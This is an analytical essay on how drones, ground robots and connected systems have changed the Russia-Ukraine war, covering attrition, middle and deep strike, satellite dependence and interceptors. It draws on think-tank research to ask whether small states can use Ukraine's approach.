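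The saving would also be smaller than the number of drones per pilot suggests. If a drone unit of 100 people has 25 pilots, and each learns to control five drones instead of one, the unit could fly as many drones as before with five pilots. It would still need the other 75 people, so its size would fall by only 20 percent. If it kept all 25 pilots and flew five times as many drones, it would need more technicians and deliveries. Another obstacle is that radio-controlled FPV drones sent to the same place at the same time can interfere with one another's signals, as Watling and Reynolds found.

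Ground robots have had the clearest effect on people so far. In early 2025, Watling and Reynolds judged them too unreliable for commanders to trust them with the wounded. By January 2026, they were carrying out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions a month, according to *Robots at work* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. In October they carried out 31,398, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). That is a little over 1,000 a day, or somewhat less than one a day for each kilometre of front.

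Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. According to *Over 9 000 frontline missions in March*, the ministry has expanded mission reporting in Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield system, and units earn points for completed missions. But the number of units using ground robots also rose, from 67 in November 2025 to 167 in March 2026, so much of the increase is probably real.

These robots take over some of the army's most dangerous work, but each still needs people to run it. In *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, Mukhina (2026) describes a recent mission in which a robot drove itself for almost 20 km along a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand. The crew had less work because they no longer had to steer, but they were still needed to watch for mines and Russian drones.

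Ground robots therefore do more to save lives than to reduce the number of positions an army must fill. Saving soldiers' lives matters a great deal in a war of attrition. Kevliuk and colleagues cite Ukrainian military officials who think robots could cut losses in combat units by roughly 30 percent. If so, a unit that now needs 100 replacements a month for its casualties would need about 70. A small state would benefit even if its army stayed the same size.

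It would have to keep replacing the robots, however. Russian drones and artillery attack robots carrying wounded soldiers, so a single evacuation can take four machines (Murdoch 2026, *Four ground robots for one evacuation*). Ukraine attacks Russian robots in the same way. It claims to have hit over 4,000 in 2026 and says these losses are forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The claim may be exaggerated, because the General Staff's own count since 2022 is only 3,213. Still, an army that came to depend on robots and then ran out of them would have to send troops and armoured vehicles in their place.

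Few ground robots are used in combat. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer with a commercial interest in promoting them, told Janes that only "a very small number" of its machines had combat roles (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). The most ambitious attempt reported so far came near Lyman in the autumn of 2026, when Ukraine reportedly sent 28 armed robots against Russian positions without any soldiers. Russian drones defeated them. Defense Express attributes the account of the attack to Russian sources, so the details are uncertain. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the failure matters little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

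### Connected systems and AI

In RUSI's *Views from Ukraine on Digitalised Warfare* (2026), Noah Sylvia draws on observations and conversations in Ukraine to argue that AI has mattered less to the country's success than connecting its data and systems. Software often performs a single task, such as tracking an object on video or helping a drone navigate without satellite signals, but it rarely takes over a whole job. Ukraine's Sky Sentinel gun turrets, for example, can in theory engage Russian drones by themselves, but people usually control them remotely. Users told Sylvia that the autonomous function was immature and largely ineffective because its developers lacked good training data.

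Sylvia thinks the lack of data is a general problem. AI models need large amounts of reliable data, and Ukraine's army is so decentralised that even routine information about the battlefield can be hard to collect. The brigades' independence lets them improve their drones quickly, but it also makes the army as a whole harder to automate.

Connecting systems can still save labour, because if a reconnaissance crew can pass a target to any attack crew within range, fewer crews have to search for their own targets. But somebody has to build and run the network, and Sylvia stresses that this takes a central authority strong enough to make different units and suppliers work together. A small state may find this coordination easier than a large one and could start it in peacetime, but it would still need enough crews to act on the information.

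### What still needs infantry

Kevliuk and colleagues are enthusiastic about robots but still call infantry "indispensable". One reason is the weather. In RUSI's *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts* (2026), Watling expected Russian forces to make some progress in late November as worsening weather made Ukraine's drones less efficient. Rain and fog also help attackers approach unseen, so attacks are most likely when a defender who relies on drones is weakest.

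A thin line also has gaps, and Kofman describes how Russian soldiers, alone or in pairs, try to walk through them guided by a drone. When one gets through, others follow the same path and gather behind the Ukrainian positions. Ukrainian drones kill many of them on the way, but neither side firmly controls the ground between those positions. For March 2026, the Ukrainian mapping site DeepState showed a Russian gain of about 160 square kilometres, while Finnish analysts counted 25.

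An army also needs people to retake ground. At Kupiansk in the autumn of 2025, Ukrainian drone units cut off the Russian troops and wore them down, and infantry then gradually retook most of the city. Kofman treats this as a model for other attacks because it avoided an assault with heavy losses. But the operation was slow and took place on a secondary front.

Watling thinks Ukraine will have to counterattack more often. Russian troops are threatening the hills at the centre of Ukraine's main defensive belt in Donbas, so it can no longer give up ground to gain time. He writes that how far Ukraine can counterattack depends on building up reserves and on getting its ground and drone forces to work more closely together. Ukraine has to find those reserves while its drone units are recruiting from the same army.

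## What Ukraine gained, how Russia answered and how far the lesson carries

### The front

In its 2023 offensive, Ukraine planned to gather armour, infantry and artillery at one point and overwhelm the Russian defenders there. *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025) explains why this now tends to fail for either army. Drones and other sensors reveal attackers while they are still assembling, and Ukrainian units routinely use the warning to lay mines on the expected route. Precise weapons then hit the most important vehicles, such as those that clear mines, and defenders in neighbouring sectors can join in without moving. Troops who get through soon run short of supplies, because the defender attacks the roads behind them. By 2025 Ukraine could systematically find and attack Russian troops in a belt of about 30 km.

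Russia copied these methods. At the start of 2025, according to Kofman, the kill zone lay over Russian forces. By the end of the year it covered the two sides more evenly, thanks to Russia's larger drone units, its numbers and elite formations such as Rubicon. Russian units also hunted Ukrainian drone crews, because pilots forced further back cannot reach as far behind Russian lines. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, attributes Russia's advance at Pokrovsk that autumn to months of attacks on Ukrainian supply routes (*Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk*, 2025). Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, thinks Russia closed the gap in 2025 but never overtook Ukraine.

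Lee's comment appears in the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), which gives several reasons why the advantage then swung back to Ukraine. In February 2026, Ukraine got Russian forces cut off from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Russia expanded Rubicon by lowering its entry standards, and moved drone units under a central command, which left many ordinary brigades without drone units of their own. The price of a 50 km spool of fibre-optic cable rose from about $300 to $2,500, which hurt Russia more because it uses more cable-guided drones.

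Russia also struggled to find pilots. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, says that a four-month drive to recruit students reached only 16 percent of its target. He is not a neutral source, but ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) also concludes that Russia lacks the skilled people to expand Rubicon. A large population evidently does not guarantee enough skilled crews. The shortage may reflect conditions in Russia more than a problem common to large states, because educated Russians fear that the army will use them as assault infantry whatever it promises.

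Russia's advance has slowed a great deal. ISW estimates that Russia gained 13.2 square kilometres a day in 2025, or about 400 a month, while DeepState recorded a gain of 141 in all of April 2026. The two groups map the front differently, but DeepState is not known for undercounting Russian gains. Its figure for March was more than six times that of the Finnish analysts.

### Losses and recruits

From 2022 to 2024, Russia recruited enough soldiers to replace its losses and still put 30 percent of recruits into new formations. Its military grew from about 900,000 people to 1.3 million by 2025, according to Kofman. In 2025, almost all of the 30,000 to 35,000 monthly recruits replaced losses, and by December more soldiers were being killed or seriously injured than recruited. In November 2026, Watling put Russian casualties at more than 35,000 a month and expected the force to shrink over a full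 year for the first time since 2022.

The two men may not be counting the same categories of wounded. But if their figures are roughly comparable, Russia's losses have risen only modestly since 2025, and the fall in recruitment, 12 percent on Kluge's count, may matter about as much as that rise. The larger change is that Russia now gains much less ground for its losses. Ukraine's then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed 35,203 Russians killed or seriously wounded in April, about 250 for each square kilometre of Russian gains that DeepState recorded. If Russia lost 30,000 to 35,000 a month in 2025, it was losing roughly 75 to 90 per square kilometre then.

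Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin argue in RAND's *Ukraine's Winning Strategy Against Russia* (2026) that Ukraine is winning by attrition, which most analysts had expected to favour Russia because it has three times as many people. They credit Ukraine's drone industry, its command software and a points system that lets units exchange video evidence of their kills for more drones. Fedorov's plan aimed to kill 200 Russians per square kilometre and eliminate at least 50,000 each month. Even by his own count, Ukraine fell well short of the monthly target in April.

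Gentile and Radin's historical examples are less encouraging for small states than their argument. Grant wore down the Confederacy and the Allies wore down Germany in 1918, but in both cases the winning side had more people and more industry. Gentile and Radin also acknowledge that over 300 Russian soldiers are killed every day with little effective opposition in Russia.

Kyiv does not publish its losses, so comparing them with Russia's requires an outside estimate. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months*, cites an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, of 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian casualties up to June 2026. That averages 10,000 to 12,000 a month. Russia's current rate is about three times as high, but so is its population, so on this rough comparison the two countries are losing similar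 shares of their people. The ratio may now be better for Ukraine, because Mykhailo Drapatyi, who replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief in July, says Ukraine's monthly losses have fallen by a quarter in four months.

Ukraine and Russia have suffered equal losses in proportion to their size, which is a considerable achievement for Ukraine because Russia is three times as large. But attrition favours Ukraine only as long as Putin thinks another mobilisation would be worse for him than a shrinking army.

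### Middle strike and the satellite link

In February 2026, Russia still had the advantage in attacks more than about 20 miles behind the front, and Kofman wrote that Ukraine often lacked cheap weapons for that distance. Russia had extended its reach in January by fitting many of its drones with Starlink terminals, as ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes. A satellite link lets a pilot steer a drone beyond the horizon, out of range of ordinary radio signals, to attack a moving lorry.

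Losing Starlink set Russia back, but Ukraine also needed many more weapons of its own, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's Robot Warriors and a Behind-the-Lines Blitz*. Zelensky said in May that attacks at 20 km or more had quadrupled since February. The Hornet, one of the drones Ukraine used, costs about $5,000 and can fly up to 200 km. Kyle Glen, an investigator who tracks such attacks, counted nearly 80 on Russian air defence and jamming equipment in March and April, an increase of 300 percent.

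Putiata says Russia used to keep its depots and command posts 60 to 80 km from the front and has moved them to 100 or 120 km, in some cases further. A lorry that drives 110 km to the front instead of 70 can make about a third fewer trips in the same driving time, so the campaign reduces Russian deliveries to the front even when the drones miss the lorries.

The Insider's *Ukraine's "middle strike"* gives a more restrained assessment, that Ukraine had moved closer to parity in attacks on supplies and was ahead in destroying air defences. By November, Watling considered middle strike an area of Ukrainian advantage, though Russia was starting to attack vehicles well behind the front with drones that relay signals to one another. Money also limits the campaign. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says in PBS News' *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* that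 he has 14 percent of what he would need for a full campaign against Crimea.

Ukraine's advantage also depends on a satellite network that it does not control. Many of its middle-strike drones use Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink. After sudden restrictions on the service in October 2026, commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, according to AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026). Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that drones using Starshield could no longer fly faster than 160 km an hour, about half the previous speed of some of the most-used types. At that speed, a drone takes an hour instead of half an hour to reach a target 160 km away, which gives a convoy time to leave and air defences more time to shoot.

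Who imposed the limit is disputed. Musk says the use of Starshield is up to the US government. According to Zelensky, SpaceX denied any restrictions and blamed a technical issue, but he does not believe this. Watling calls the limit American interference and wants Ukraine's other partners to pay for alternatives. Vivdych (2026) reports in *US wants Ukraine's strikes closer to the front* that the limits remained unresolved in late November, while the Pentagon's Elbridge Colby was urging Ukraine to aim at targets nearer the front.

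Dependence on one American company's satellites thus weakened Russia in February and Ukraine in October. A small state can build drones in workshops, but it could hardly launch a comparable satellite network alone. It would need an ally whose aims matched its own, or a less capable substitute such as relay drones.

### Deep strike

In *Precise Mass in Action*, Plichta found that Ukraine's one-way attack drone campaign severely harmed Russia between June 2022 and January 2025, even though the drones were vulnerable. Critics of cheap long-range drones had argued that they were too easy to shoot down to matter. Plichta used journalists' and independent researchers' records of the attacks and the damage. In a summary for Asia Times, he gives estimates that damage to oil facilities between late 2024 and early 2025 could have cost Russia more than $700 million. NATO officials said that attacks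 in early 2024 temporarily halted about 15 percent of Russia's refining capacity.

His explanation is that Russia has a lot of air defence but also the largest territory on earth, so it has to guess where the next attack will come. Russia put air defence systems on Moscow rooftops and moved others to reassure the public, which left other places less protected.

The $700 million in direct damage was less than half a percent of what Russia spends each year on its military and the war, which is roughly $160 billion, or close to eight percent of its GDP. The drones were not especially cheap per hit either. About one in ten reaches its target, according to a RUSI estimate reported in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Plichta says such drones tend to cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so the ten needed for one hit cost about as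 much as a missile. But Ukraine could build drones when it had few missiles, and the nine that fail still use up Russian air-defense ammunition. Militarnyi describes Russian Buk launchers that often carry only one or two missiles.

The campaign of 2026 did much more damage. Stanimir Dobrev writes in RUSI's *Ukraine Has Imposed a Kerosene Shortage on Russia* that between mid-May and mid-July, local news in all but two of Russia's 83 regions reported petrol stations running out of some type of fuel. Moscow has banned petrol exports until the end of January 2027 and is also restricting diesel exports. Dobrev estimates that Ukrainian attacks and necessary maintenance have together reduced refining capacity by 30 to 50 percent. He infers this partly from the diesel ban, since Russia normally uses only about half the diesel it makes. The estimate is rough because a government might ban exports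 as a precaution before losing its whole surplus.

A fuel shortage does not necessarily leave the Russian state short of money. In April, Ukrainian attacks forced Russia to cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day, but its oil revenue was higher than a year earlier because the war in Iran had raised prices.

### Russia's raids and the limits of cheap interceptors

Russia has answered with larger raids. On 13 and 14 May 2026 it launched 1,567 drones, and Ukraine's air force said it had shot down or jammed 1,473 of them, or 94 percent. An adviser to the defence minister credited interceptor drones with around 30 percent of the kills. One interceptor, the Sting, brought down over 300. It costs about $2,300, while the most basic Shahed is thought to cost at least $35,000, so Ukraine could use 15 Stings on each Shahed and still spend less than Russia. For this type of weapon, Ukraine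 had solved the cost problem that made the Houthis' drones so troublesome for the US Navy.

Ukraine cannot stop ballistic missiles with drones, which are far too slow to catch them. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan write in CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* that Ukraine often intercepts more than 85 percent of Shahed-type drones but has stopped only 10.2 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026. About 150 of the 167 that Russia had fired by the summer therefore got through. To stop more, Ukraine would need Patriot interceptors, which it does not make. Jensen and Atalan think licensed production there could take years to start.

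The jet-powered versions of the Geran also threaten Ukraine's success against drones. Watling says they cruise too high for cheap interceptors, and Tollast, after interviewing people in Ukrainian air defence, writes that these interceptors have little chance of catching them. Cook reports, however, that pilots had been using Starshield to fly interceptors into jet-powered drones. A speed limit of 160 km an hour must make this much harder.

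In *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*, published by RUSI in November 2026, Tollast thinks that the ability to adapt quickly depends on engineering capacity that a country has built up over a long time. Ukraine tested the Sting in late 2024, recorded its first kill with an interceptor drone in May 2025, and shot down 150 drones with interceptors in a single raid that September, which is extraordinarily quick by the usual standards of arms procurement. But in early 2025, analysts at Ukraine's Centre for Defence Reforms had seen that Russia was about to move to jets. Nobody acted on their warning, and most of the effort stayed on propeller drones. Tollast thinks Russia's jets came out of a military-industrial strategy pursued for years.

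CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes the same family of drones as a success of rapid development, with competing design teams in parallel factories, Chinese commercial electronics and constant feedback from the battlefield. Both accounts can be true of different parts of the weapon. An engineer can add a camera or a new radio to a Geran in weeks, but making jet engines in quantity takes specialised factories and experience. A critic of propeller drones, writing for War on the Rocks, argues that better software will not overcome the physical limit on their speed, and recommends cheap missiles and lasers instead.

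This partly supports the Gillis' argument about experience, which failed for the FPV drone but seems to hold for the next step up. Small states can build such experience, as Israel has, but not in every field, and they have to choose their fields before they know what the enemy will build.

### Drones or conventional firepower

Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, does not think NATO should follow Ukraine's example. In *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (RUSI, 2025), he argues that Russia has the best defences against drones in the world and that they improve with every month of fighting in Ukraine. Like Kofman, he stresses that Ukraine's drones work alongside minefields and artillery, without which Russia could handle them much more easily. He thinks NATO would do better to build on its strength in the air. Once aircraft can reach their targets, guided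 bombs that cost $20,000 to $30,000 can destroy armoured vehicles, factories and command posts, and one jet can carry several.

Bronk also pointed out that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite being a world leader in drones. That argument is weaker now than it was in the summer of 2025, when Russia's force in Ukraine was larger than ever. Still, Ukraine has mostly stopped Russia from advancing rather than driven it out, and its counterattacks have been small.

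Zagorodnyuk thinks the drone methods Ukraine developed would help NATO as well. He accepts that shortages of aircraft and infantry pushed Ukraine towards drones, but rejects the view that they are a "poor man's airpower" that Ukraine uses only because it lacks a modern air force. Aircraft and long-range missiles are expensive and in limited supply, and Russian air defences would shoot some of them down. Middle-strike drones can keep up the pressure without control of the air. When 19 Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, NATO spent far more on stopping them than they had cost, and Zagorodnyuk asks what it would do against hundreds at a time.

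This is a good reason for NATO to have drones, and Bronk does not dispute it. He wants them to open the way for aircraft and artillery, much as Horowitz and Schwartz recommend. It is unclear whether NATO's aircraft could break Russian air defences, and the war in Ukraine cannot show this because neither side has had an air force strong enough to try. For most small states, Bronk's advice means relying on allies with large air forces.

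Iran's recent wars provide evidence for both men. In 2025 Israel, with about a ninth of Iran's population, used conventional airpower to devastating effect against a country with hundreds of thousands of drones, as Bronk notes. A small state prevailed with some of the most expensive weapons available. In the war of 2026, Iranian drones did more than a billion dollars' worth of damage to American facilities in the Gulf, and the defenders often fired missiles that cost far more than the drones. By March, over 200 Ukrainian specialists had gone to the region to help. Gulf states such as Qatar are rich and have few people, but they had not acquired a cheap defence in time. "There is no off-the-shelf solution that you can just buy," Tollast said in CBS News' *U.S. turns to Ukraine for drone defense expertise in Iran war* (2026).

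Bronk thinks Ukraine's experience would be even less useful to the United States in a war with China. In his Foreign Affairs article *America's Drone Delusion* (2025), he points out that FPV drones steered by cable reach about 15 miles, while American forces would have to fight across thousands of miles of ocean. Uncrewed aircraft with enough range to accompany fighters are expected to cost up to $30 million each, which makes them too expensive to lose in large numbers. China has the world's largest drone industry, yet it is concentrating its military effort on crewed aircraft, warships and missiles, and should have around 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030.

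Taiwan's position would differ from America's. Bronk thinks it could benefit greatly from using hundreds of thousands or even millions of small drones against troops landing on its beaches. But he warns that in Ukraine, Russia's heavy glide bombs, which aircraft release from more than 40 miles behind the front, threaten soldiers in fortified positions more than drones do. Taiwan's drones could inflict heavy losses on a landing force and still leave their own crews exposed to Chinese bombs and missiles.

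### Little room

Michael Carpenter, a former American ambassador, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's innovations had negated Russia's two great advantages, its population and its geographic depth. He is partly right about depth. Ukraine has repeatedly hit the drone factory at Yelabuga in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 km away, and Plichta's study shows how a huge territory becomes a burden when any part of it might need air defence. A small country has fewer places to guard and can concentrate its defences around them. But an attacker also knows where those places are, and can send enough weapons at them to use up its interceptors.

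Distance still protects a country in other ways. Watling describes a contested zone usually about 15 km across, and behind it another 30 km or so from which drones and artillery can reach that zone. Singapore is about 50 km wide, so a front like Ukraine's would take up nearly the whole country. Tallinn, Estonia's capital, is about 200 km from the Russian border, and all of mainland Estonia is within middle-strike range. Russia moved its depots back to 120 km from the front as Ukraine's drones improved. If Estonia kept moving its depots back in the same way, it would soon reach the sea. Its drone workshops would be exposed to the cheap weapons that Ukraine uses against lorries as well as to long-range ones.

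Ukraine also used its territory to gain time. Russian troops reached the outskirts of Kyiv in 2022, and Zelensky announced the plan for a million drones almost two years after the invasion began. In between, Ukraine could lose ground, move people and factories west, and learn from its mistakes.

A small country also could not count on an attacker moving as slowly as Russia did in 2025, when it faced a kill zone that Ukraine had spent years building. It would need drones, trained crews and minefields in place on the first day, before an attacker could repeat Russia's rapid advances of early 2022.

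Allies can provide some of the space a small state lacks. A Baltic state could put factories and reserve stocks in Poland, Sweden or Finland, where Russia could attack them only by widening the war. Taiwan could do the same in Japan, but the weapons would have to cross a sea that Chinese aircraft, ships and missiles can reach.
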